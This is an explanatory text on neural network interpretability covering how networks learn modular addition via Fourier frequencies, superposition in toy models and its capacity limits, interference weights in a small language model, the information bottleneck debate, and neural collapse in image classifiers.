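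1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the remaining error. The loss barely moves. The neurons grow as they turn, and the first to reach a certain size becomes active.
2. The active neurons together reduce the loss as far as they can. This changes the remaining error, and the dormant neurons start again with a new goal.

For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues replace the one-hot code with shifted copies of an arbitrary pattern x. The correlation in the first phase then has nearly the same form as the sum above, but each frequency is also weighted according to its strength in x. Dormant neurons align with the strongest frequency and learn it, leaving the next strongest for the following round. The minimum waiting time is inversely proportional to the cube of the strength, so halving a frequency's strength makes the minimum eight times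 as long, other things being equal. In a test with p = 20 and a pattern made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, an 18-neuron network learned the waves in that order.

A one-hot code contains all frequencies in equal strength, so this rule predicts no order for the standard task, and the outcome must depend on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a competition between frequencies within each neuron. A frequency tends to win if it starts out large and its phases already nearly satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. This would explain why networks trained from different seeds learn different frequencies.

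The theory assumes tiny starting weights, two layers and squared activations. It also assumes that neurons of one frequency become active together. Kunin and colleagues prove that the theory matches gradient flow, but only for a much simpler kind of linear network. Like Morwani and colleagues, they train on all p² pairs, so neither theory explains why a network trained on 30% of the table gets the rest right, or why it takes so long to do so.

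The waves depend on the statistics of the training data, which Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* are cyclic shifts. Increasing a by one moves every answer along by one. The Fourier transform separates any such shift into independent frequencies, so the frequencies develop almost without affecting one another. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained on its own need not settle on one frequency.

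### Other operations

Modular addition is a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The rotations and reflections of a triangle form another group, in which the order of the operations matters. The Fourier transform extends to groups, with small matrices called irreducible representations in place of waves. Morwani and colleagues extend their theorem to some of these groups. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that two-layer networks with tiny starting weights learn one representation at a time for any finite group, again in an order that depends on the input code.

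Depth makes a large difference when a network has to combine a sequence of k elements. A two-layer network combines them all at once and needs a width on the order of 2^k. A recurrent network can combine them one after another in k steps, and a deep network can combine neighbouring pairs in about log k layers. For sixteen elements, the two-layer network needs a width in the tens of thousands or more, while the recurrent network needs sixteen steps and the deep network needs about four layers.

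The theory may not always describe real networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the rotation algorithm to other groups, including permutations. McCracken and colleagues report that a later team found a different mechanism in permutation networks trained under the same conditions, based on sorting the permutations into subsets.

Networks learned modular multiplication, but Gromov could not find weights for it, and the learned weights seemed to use all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows, for a transformer that multiplies modulo 113, that this appearance came from the choice of waves. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying powers of 3 means adding their exponents. When the numbers are ordered by exponent instead of by size, the embedding contains only a few frequencies, as it does for addition, and the neurons fall into clear groups.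 The same weights can therefore look disorderly or simple depending on the coordinates, and there is no general method for finding the right coordinates.

Circles also occur in large language models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and co-authors on Llama-3.1-8B. The model uses the same components for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Like the modular addition network, it combines several circles. A circle with a period of 5 can't distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19, but one with a period of 20 can.

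### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether all networks that learn modular addition use the same algorithm. They called the one described by Nanda and colleagues the clock, and reported a second one, the pizza. It also starts with circles, but takes the midpoint between the points for a and b:

midpoint = cos(πk(a − b)/p) × (cos(πk(a + b)/p), sin(πk(a + b)/p))

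The line from the centre through this midpoint depends only on a + b, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the disc the midpoint lies in. For this it needs absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute, and no multiplication. The weakness of the method is that the midpoint comes close to the centre when a and b are on opposite sides. On a clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both give the exact centre. The score is

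|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

so the network should be less confident about some pairs than about others with the same sum.

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern, with p = 59, in a transformer whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. For each of its three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. One circle alone gave 33% accuracy and all three gave 91%, because each does well on some of the inputs where the others do poorly. When the researchers gradually changed the attention from constant to normal, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched closer to normal attention. These results cover only networks with clearly circular embeddings, which were about a third of the one-layer runs and around a tenth of the deeper ones.

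Two later studies dispute that these are different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues see both as versions of one method, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine its value modulo 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, that value is 10. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the correct answer is in every group. With a prime modulus, the groups have no sharp boundaries, so the method is only approximate.

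Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency together, including in networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In both the clock and the pizza, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same filled disc. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur in practice.

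The evidence for a common representation at this stage is strong, but the outputs of the two original networks still differ. On a scale where 0 means that the difference a − b fully determines the score of the correct answer, the pizza network had a value of 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. The networks may therefore share a representation but process it differently afterwards. The main uncertainty is where and how the network combines the two angles (step 2 of the algorithm). All these accounts agree on the circles, the small set of frequencies in transformers, and the way the frequencies add up.

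### Many neurons for a few frequencies

An interpreter would probably learn very little from a list of the pairs that activate one neuron, since they lie in regular stripes across the whole table. Most neurons can be described well as waves, using a frequency and a few phases. Of the 512 neurons in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, 433 had more than 85% of their variance at a single frequency. This is more orderly than a deep linear network, where each neuron generally carries a mixture of all the modes.

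It is not very efficient, though. Those 433 neurons share five frequencies, about 87 neurons for each. Kunin and colleagues show that six neurons with squared activations can represent one frequency exactly, so 30 could represent all five. The comparison is rough because ReLU neurons are less suited to the task. Some of the extra neurons are also useful, since in Gromov's solution additional neurons repeat the same frequencies with new phases, which helps the unwanted terms cancel.

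Other parts seem to be left over from training. The pizza network's embedding had three more circles, which worked best where the main three were weakest. The extra circles gave 16.7% accuracy on their own, while the main three reached 99.7% without them. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles helped early in training, before weight decay made them nearly irrelevant.

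## A small network with more features than neurons

The modular addition transformer uses hundreds of neurons for five frequencies. A language model probably has more features to represent than neurons in a layer, because texts mention so many people, places and topics. Superposition would let the layer store them anyway, by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. Only m directions can be at right angles to each other in m dimensions, so with more than m features, some directions overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up part of the features whose directions overlap with it, an error called interference.

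Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to represent more features than they have neurons. Their toy model is still the standard example.

### From dropping features to packing them

The network receives n numbers, which play the role of features. Each one is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W maps them to m hidden values, with m smaller than n, and the same matrix, transposed, maps these back:

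h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network has to reproduce its input. Its loss is the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance of the feature. If wᵢ is the column of W that belongs to feature i, the output for that feature before the ReLU is

(wᵢ·wᵢ)xᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

where the sum runs over all other features and is the interference.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network 20 features and five hidden dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store additional ones, at first as pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones did so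 later.

Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S. Storing an extra feature removes an error that would occur whenever that feature is active, so the benefit is proportional to p. Without the ReLU, interference also causes error whenever a single feature is active. The ReLU removes negative interference on an inactive feature by setting its output to zero, which is the correct value. For two features stored in opposite directions, errors then remain only when both are active, which has probability p². Making the features ten times rarer therefore reduces the benefit tenfold and the error from interference a hundredfold.

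In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), networks with 20 dimensions for 100 features dropped most features when each was active at least 30% of the time, and stored all 100 when each was active at most 2% of the time.

### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case. Two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores them as a single number, h = x₁ − x₂, and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

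If only x₁ is active, h = 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0. If only x₂ is active, h = −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1. The readout fails only when both are active, because they cancel and both outputs are 0. The mean squared error for each feature is therefore p². Since each feature has variance p(1 − p), the readout explains this share of it:

1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

A linear readout does worse than a nonlinear one when the features are sparse. Half the variance of h comes from the other feature, so the best linear estimate of x₁, which is p + h/2, explains half the variance of x₁ for every p.

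| Probability p | Variance explained, ReLU | Variance explained, best linear | Total error, both packed | Total error, one dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |

The last two columns compare packing both features and using the ReLU readout with storing one feature exactly and always outputting p for the other. Packing is better when p is below one third. Elhage and colleagues found a similarly abrupt switch in trained networks and compared it to a phase change in physics.

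### Five features in a plane

The best trained networks arranged five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, as a regular pentagon in two dimensions. Gradient descent often ended in worse arrangements, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the version with the lowest loss.

A feature's capacity measures what fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

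Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1, and each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = ½. In a pentagon of unit vectors, each feature has two neighbours at 72° and two more distant ones at 144°. The cosines of these angles are 0.309 and −0.809, so

C = 1/(1 + 2 × 0.0955 + 2 × 0.6545) = 1/2.5 = 2/5

The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, and five times 2/5 uses up both.

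Capacity describes how the features are arranged but doesn't measure how accurately they can be read. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are zero, the five readings before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A negative bias can remove the two 0.31 readings, but it also lowers the readings of features that are present, so the trained networks use a slight negative bias and lengthen the vectors to compensate.

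Interference is worse when two non-neighbouring features are active. Without a bias, the output for each is only 0.19, while the output for the inactive feature between them is 0.62. If all five features are equally active, they cancel out, so no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one.

Elhage and colleagues also found triangles, with a capacity of 2/3 per feature, and tetrahedra, with 3/4. They suspect that such neat shapes are at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

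### Where polysemantic neurons come from

Each hidden neuron in the pentagon responds to at least four of the five features, so packing makes neurons polysemantic. But a polysemantic neuron is not proof of packing. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of the features, using a definition from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues' *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's and a single decoder can recover all the features to a stated accuracy.

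This definition excludes layers whose neurons are polysemantic only because of a rotation, as in network B of the deep linear example, because the features' directions stay at right angles to each other.

Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, even when a network has at least as many neurons as features. This is called incidental polysemanticity. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of a 2024 study by Lecomte and co-authors, the random starting weights sometimes favour the same neuron for several features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep those features on that neuron.

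When researchers know the features, they can easily tell these causes apart. They can detect a rotation from the angles between directions, and they can prove packing by recovering more features than there are dimensions. In a trained language model, the features are unknown, and according to Shi and colleagues nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, so researchers still dispute whether superposition explains the polysemantic neurons in real models.

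### How wide a layer must be to store features

Suppose at most k of the n features are active at once. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m. In the worst case, the interference from all k active features has the same sign and adds up to k/√m, so m has to grow like k² to keep the error small.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that about k² log n dimensions are enough for a linear readout to work on every such input. They also prove that a linear readout needs about (k²/log k)·log(n/k) dimensions even with the best choice of directions, and that adding a bias and an activation function barely helps. A sparse decoder, which searches for the smallest total activation that could have produced h, needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions. For a million features with 20 active, k² log n is about 5,500 and k log(n/k)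 is about 216, leaving out constants.

The requirement is quadratic because the readout must succeed on every input. On a typical input, much of the interference cancels, and Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that a linear readout then needs only about k log n dimensions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, find the same contrast for the toy model's ReLU readout when features are either on or off. With suitable directions, this readout almost always identifies the active features if up to about m/log n are active at random, but only about √m can be active if it must never fail.

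### Computing is more expensive than storing

A layer also has to compute new features from the stored ones, such as the AND of two features, which is 1 only if both are active. Shi and colleagues describe a lower bound on layer width that Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved in 2024. It applies to a network design that, with suitable weights, can compute any ordering of a list of N different ANDs. There are N! orderings, so the weights must contain about N log N bits to specify one. A layer with m inputs and m outputs has m² weights, so if the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, m must be at least of order √(N log N).

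For a million ANDs, this comes to about 4,500 neurons, again ignoring constants. Storing the million results would take on the order of log N dimensions, or about 20, if only a few are active at once. Computing the results therefore takes many more neurons than storing them, but still far fewer than a million. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the bound.

The bound does not apply to a network that computes only one fixed list. Hänni and co-authors (2024) found a method that needs fewer neurons to compute the ANDs of all pairs of n features. Each neuron receives a random selection of the features and has a bias of −1, so it responds when at least two of them are active. The AND of a particular pair can be read by averaging the neurons connected to both features. The required width grows roughly like √n if the inputs are in superposition, and only like log⁸ n if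 each input has its own neuron. But for a million features log⁸ n is about 25 billion, so the log⁸ n result has little bearing on networks of realistic size.

The number of dimensions the stored vector needs also depends on the exact requirement. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate this number for the case where a separate unit reads off each pairwise AND. When the number of active features is very small compared with n, it ranges from 2k log n to 16k log n. The lower figure applies if all answers must almost always be right and each unit uses the best threshold. The higher figure applies if the average number of errors must vanish and each unit's threshold is fixed halfway between its values for one and two active features. Making the average vanish is harder because the units share the same interference, so a rare input can cause many errors at once.

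### The dispute over compressed computation

None of these proofs shows that training finds such solutions. In 2025, Dan Braun and co-authors reported an apparent example. They trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes ReLU(x) perfectly for 50 features and ignores the rest. They concluded that the network was computing more functions than it had neurons.

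Shi and colleagues describe two later studies that complicate this. Bhagat and co-authors (2026) showed that the original set-up unintentionally mixed the features together, which added a linear term to the target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the unmixed task. Trained on squared error, it again handled half the features and dropped the rest. Trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more than many small ones, it spread its errors across all 100 features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. When the researchers transplanted one feature's activation pattern to the neurons of another, the output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested.

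So a network can learn to compute in superposition, but the original experiment was not good evidence for it, and the result depends on the loss function. The outputs in the later experiment were also too small, with an average slope of 0.81 instead of 1.

### When features occur together

The toy examples used independent features, but words in a text are correlated. If two features always have the same value and both point in the same direction with length √½, the reading for the first is ½x₁ + ½x₂. This equals x₁, with half of the correct value coming from the interference term ½x₂.

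Prieto and colleagues studied this effect with real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each of about 1.6 million Wikipedia passages, and trained the toy model to reproduce these lists. With 200 hidden dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The months formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. "December" also helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The ReLU still removed some of the remaining interference.

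The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. Storing n features separately takes vectors of about unit length, so the squared weights sum to about n, whereas using the m strongest patterns of co-occurrence gives a sum of only m. Weight decay therefore favours the shared patterns, even when there is room for more separate features.

In a smaller test with 12 features correlated in a cycle, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle when the layer had fewer than six dimensions, and in opposite pairs when it had six to ten. With 12 dimensions, each feature got its own.

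### Interference in a language model's weights

Interference also affects the connections between features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic studied this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights that they trained on English text and code. Each part of the transformer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a running sum of activations that has 256 dimensions here.

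To get more readable units, the researchers replaced the layer's 1,024 neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the layer while keeping few units active at a time. They multiplied the weight matrices to find how strongly tokens (words or parts of words), positions and features directly affect one another and the next-token scores. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights", which can't all vary independently because the model has only 2.9 million real weights.

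For each virtual weight, effectiveness measures how much it changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness measures how much the loss rises without it. An interference weight is one that is irrelevant or harmful. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to a next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight can only do harm, though it does very little harm because other contributions outweigh it. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second. These are much more plausible next tokens, and "E" does follow "IN" in words such as ACETYLCHOLINE.

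Large weights are sometimes helpful. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on parts of Chinese characters. But a weight's size alone does not show whether it is helpful or misleading.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights increased the loss by only 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.33. Removing 85% increased it by 0.07. However, in a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, most of them only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. Even 2% of the virtual weights is more than twice the number of weights in the original model.

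Filtering out interference therefore makes individual connections easier to read, but it doesn't give a short description of the whole model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would help more than a better filter. The transcoder is imperfect, but the "IN" example involves only tokens and so doesn't depend on it.

### Superposition and scaling laws

A language model's loss falls predictably as the model grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. Yizhou Liu and co-authors proposed in 2025 that superposition explains part of this pattern. In Shi and colleagues' summary of the argument, the squared overlap between directions spread evenly through m dimensions averages 1/m. If a model stores most of its features in superposition and interference causes most of its loss, then doubling its width should halve that loss.

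Simulations of the toy model agreed with this prediction. But when the frequencies of the features fell steeply enough from common to rare, the loss followed a different power of the width m. In openly available language models, the fitted loss fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04), so doubling the width reduced the loss by about 47%.

This is close to the prediction, but an exponent near 1 could have other causes. Liu and co-authors treated each token as a feature and examined only the final layer, which turns activations into scores for the next token. A stronger test would change the interference without changing the width and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

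### What packing saves and what it costs

Packing lets a layer represent more features than it has dimensions, but it does not increase the number of states the layer can distinguish, which depends on the layer's width and numerical precision. Packing works because only a few of the possible combinations of features occur.

Extra neurons can be useful even when fewer could represent all the features, and even when the number of nonzero weights stays the same. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained a network of eight neurons to detect whether all four inputs were active in at least one of eight groups. It reached 78.7% accuracy. They then divided each neuron's connections between two neurons, keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, and trained the network further. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept each group's inputs together, and to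 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random.

A tightly packed layer has little redundancy. Removing one of the pentagon's two neurons would force all five features onto a line, whereas many neurons in the modular addition network share the same frequency. Packing can also make a network easier to fool, because interference from small changes to many inputs can add up. Shi and colleagues report that this vulnerability more than tripled in the toy model as superposition formed. When Elimadi trained toy networks to resist such changes, the networks stored fewer features.

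The neurons are no longer natural units for interpreting the network. We must first find the features' directions, for example with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express each activation vector as a combination of a few directions. Even with the exact directions of the pentagon, some readings are ambiguous: a reading of 0.62 along a feature's direction can mean that the feature is weakly active, or that it is absent and the features on either side of it are both fully active.

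## The late layers of image classifiers

The toy networks in the previous section had to reproduce their inputs, so losing a feature always increased their error. An image classifier only has to output a label, so it can lose the background, the lighting and the breed of a dog and still correctly label the image "dog". According to one influential theory, deep networks do well on new images because training removes such details.

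### The information bottleneck

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

Here the entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains once T is known. If X is one of 4,096 equally likely inputs, H(X) is 12 bits. A layer carries all 12 bits if its activations identify the input exactly, but only one bit if it has just two states, each shared by half the inputs.

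Naftali Tishby and co-authors introduced the information bottleneck in 1999. It looks for the representation T of an input X, with label Y, that minimises

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

The first term penalises all information the representation retains about the input, the second rewards information that helps predict the label, and β sets the balance between them.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that ordinary training solves this problem without being designed to. They trained small networks with tanh activations on a yes-or-no task with 4,096 possible inputs, and divided each neuron's output range into 30 bins to calculate the mutual information. In 50 runs with different starting weights, the layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input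 over thousands more passes.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression phase to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. Once the average gradient is small, this noise moves the weights at random, which they thought erases irrelevant detail. They believed compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit. They also concluded that interpreting single neurons may be meaningless, since a great many different networks perform about equally well.

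### Bins and saturated neurons

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the result in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, an update of a 2018 conference paper), then replaced tanh with ReLU and found no compression in the ReLU layers. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using another method to estimate the information.

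A single neuron is enough to show the reason. Let its output be h = tanh(wx), where x is Gaussian, and sort h into 30 bins:

| Weight w | Measured information about x |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 4.9 bits |
| 100 | 1.1 bits |

Tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so a large weight sends almost every input to one of the two outermost bins. As weights grow during training, the measured information therefore rises and then falls. ReLU has no upper limit, so in the same model the measured information keeps rising. Without the bins, which are not part of the network, the mutual information is infinite for every nonzero w, because h determines x exactly.

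Saxe and colleagues also tested the other two claims. Gradient descent on the full dataset, which has no randomness, produced the same compression in tanh networks. Tanh networks trained on too little data compressed and still overfitted, while some linear networks generalised well without compressing. The results did support a weaker form of the intuition behind the theory. When only 30 of 100 inputs mattered, a linear network lost information about the other 70. But this happened while the network was fitting the data, and its total information about the input did not fall.

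### What remains of compression

One reply, *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), reports compression in networks both with and without tanh, using estimators that adjust to the activations. But Geiger (2020) writes in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that the compression came sometimes early and sometimes late, depending on the starting weights.

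Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the earlier experiments had been measuring how tightly the representations clustered. They added a little noise to every hidden neuron, which makes the mutual information finite. With a small amount of noise, a digit classifier made about 50 errors, as many as without any. The mutual information tracked the clustering, falling when inputs of the same class moved closer together. In networks without noise, the binned measure tracked the same clustering. Compression in these networks was therefore a real change in the geometry of the layers, even though they were not losing information in the strict sense.

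Geiger compared 20 such studies and found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for it. Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote one of the studies that disputed the link.

*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) avoided the measurement problem by using neurons that output only 0 or 1. This makes the information finite, but 10,000 test images are enough to estimate it reliably only for layers of up to about ten neurons. Most of the 375 networks compressed, typically losing at least a quarter of their peak information. The rank correlation between retained information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to +0.86, depending on the architecture and the dataset. A layer can lose information because it discards irrelevant detail or because it fails to learn the task.

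These networks are tiny, but *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) examined nine full-sized image classifiers. It measured how much of the variance in each layer's input a linear decoder could reconstruct from that layer's output. In seven of the nine networks, this share fell from nearly 100% in the first layer with filters larger than one pixel to between 10 and 40% in the last such layer. The best predictor of the share was how many independent input directions a layer has to fit into its outputs. Trained filters did not consistently preserve less than random ones, which means that much of the loss comes from the architecture rather than from learning.

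The information bottleneck therefore describes reasonably well what a classifier needs, but it poorly explains how training works or why the classifier generalises. The finding about clustering has held up better. In one of Nothnagel and Geiger's digit classifiers, the last hidden layer held slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits after training, which corresponds to about one pattern of activity for each of the ten digits.

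### Neural collapse

Ordinary networks end up with a similar arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept training after the networks classified practically every training image correctly, and observed four changes in the last hidden layer and the output weights:

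1. The representations of all training images in a class moved towards the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, became equally long and equally far apart.
3. The output weights for each class lined up with that class's mean.
4. The network's answer became the class with the nearest mean.

Three class means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a tetrahedron. The general shape is a regular simplex, and its angles follow from two facts. Let u₁, …, u_C be the directions of the C class means. They have length 1 and, if the classes are equally large, they add up to zero. If every pair has the same cosine, then

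0 = |u₁ + … + u_C|² = C + C(C − 1)·cosine

so the cosine is −1/(C − 1). For ten classes it is −0.11, an angle of about 96°. Since a squared length can't be negative, no arrangement can have a lower average cosine, and the class means are as far apart as they can all be at once.

A simplex with C corners needs only C − 1 dimensions. The last hidden layer of ResNet18, one of the networks in the study, has 512 neurons, but ten collapsed classes occupy nine dimensions. This makes the layer as a whole very easy to describe, though its individual neurons may not be, because the simplex can have any orientation in activation space.

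Longer training also improved test accuracy in 18 of the 21 combinations of network family and dataset, though the median gain over all 21 was 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, DenseNet's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.4%. Each comparison is between an earlier and a later stage of the same training run, so it can't separate the effect of collapse from other effects of longer training.

### Why the loss favours a simplex

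The networks used the cross-entropy loss. A classifier computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class c:

loss = −log(e^(z_c) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_C)))

The loss falls as the gap between the correct class's score and the other scores grows. With weight decay, as in modular addition, the best solution makes these gaps as large as possible with weights of a limited size.

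Most proofs use the unconstrained features model, which treats the last hidden layer's representations as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce anything. Weight decay then applies to these representations and to the output weights. If the representations within a class differ, replacing each with the class mean also replaces each example's scores with the class average. The average loss can't rise, because the loss is a convex function of the scores, and the weight decay penalty falls, because the representations' sum of squares does. The total is therefore minimized only when all representations within a class are identical.

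A similar argument explains the angles. If the representations and output weights have length 1 and point in the same direction for each class, the correct class's score leads another's by 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two classes. At right angles the lead is 1, and in a simplex with ten corners it is 1.11. Moving two classes further apart than this would bring others closer together, and cross-entropy rises more when a lead shrinks than it falls when a lead grows by the same amount. In 2021, Zhihui Zhu and co-authors proved that the collapsed arrangement is the global minimum of this model and that there are no other local minima where training could get stuck.

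Because the model contains no images, it predicts the same simplex even when the labels are shuffled at random. A network trained on such labels can't learn anything useful about new images, so collapse alone can't explain why a network generalises.

### Separation from layer to layer

Classes separate gradually across the layers. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations in deep image networks and, as Spiridonov and colleagues report, the classes became easier to separate with depth. Goldfeld and colleagues also found tighter clusters in deeper layers.

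A common measure of class separation divides the variance within classes by the variance between class means. Hangfeng He and Weijie Su proposed in 2022 that each layer of a well-trained network multiplies a version of this ratio by roughly the same factor. If the factor were one half, ten layers would reduce the ratio about a thousandfold. This pattern is empirical, and it is hard to prove that separation improves steadily across layers. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025), Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli criticise one such proof for assuming that each image's representation takes the shortest path through the layers, because representations of images from different classes could then collide on the way.

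### When a flatter arrangement wins

Even when several layers can all be collapsed, the best deep network does not always have a simplex in each of them. *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (2023) proved that it does for two classes, using a version of the model with several layers after the free representations. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, showed that this result fails with more than two layers or more than two classes because of low-rank bias, which also appears in deep linear networks. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended the finding to cross-entropy.

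Both papers attributed the bias to weight decay. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, found that depth alone can produce it. They studied free representations followed by L weight matrices, with no nonlinearity or weight decay. In this setup, gradient flow drives the weights towards arrangements with a large lead for their size, though not necessarily the largest possible.

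One can compare arrangements by giving the representations and each matrix a sum of squares of 1. For ten classes with one image each, the smallest lead of the correct score, in thousandths, is:

| Weight matrices L | Simplex (rank 9) | Five opposite pairs (rank 5) | Circle (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 100 | 19 |
| 2 | 37 | 45 | 14 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 1.7 |

The simplex divides each matrix's budget among nine directions, so each matrix multiplies a signal by ⅓. A circle needs only two directions, so each matrix multiplies a signal by 0.71. Neighbouring classes on the circle are 36° apart, closer than on the simplex, but with enough matrices the stronger signal outweighs the smaller angle.

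Garrod and colleagues prove that the simplex is no longer the best arrangement for L = 2 with at least six classes, or for L ≥ 3 with at least four. Under some symmetry conditions, the best arrangement in the limit of infinite depth is the circle. In their experiments with ten classes, the rank of the solution fell as they added layers.

The simplex remains a local optimum, however, so training can still end there. Garrod and colleagues also prove that random starting weights in a very wide network push early training towards collapse, which may explain why researchers find collapse so often in practice. Low-rank solutions give more confident predictions but poorer angular separation between classes, and Garrod and colleagues suspect that these solutions generalise worse.

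Súkeník and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion for residual networks and transformers, in which each block adds its output to a running sum. They prove that, with weight decay, the best solutions have a nearly collapsed last layer, and that the collapse gets closer to perfect as the number of blocks grows.

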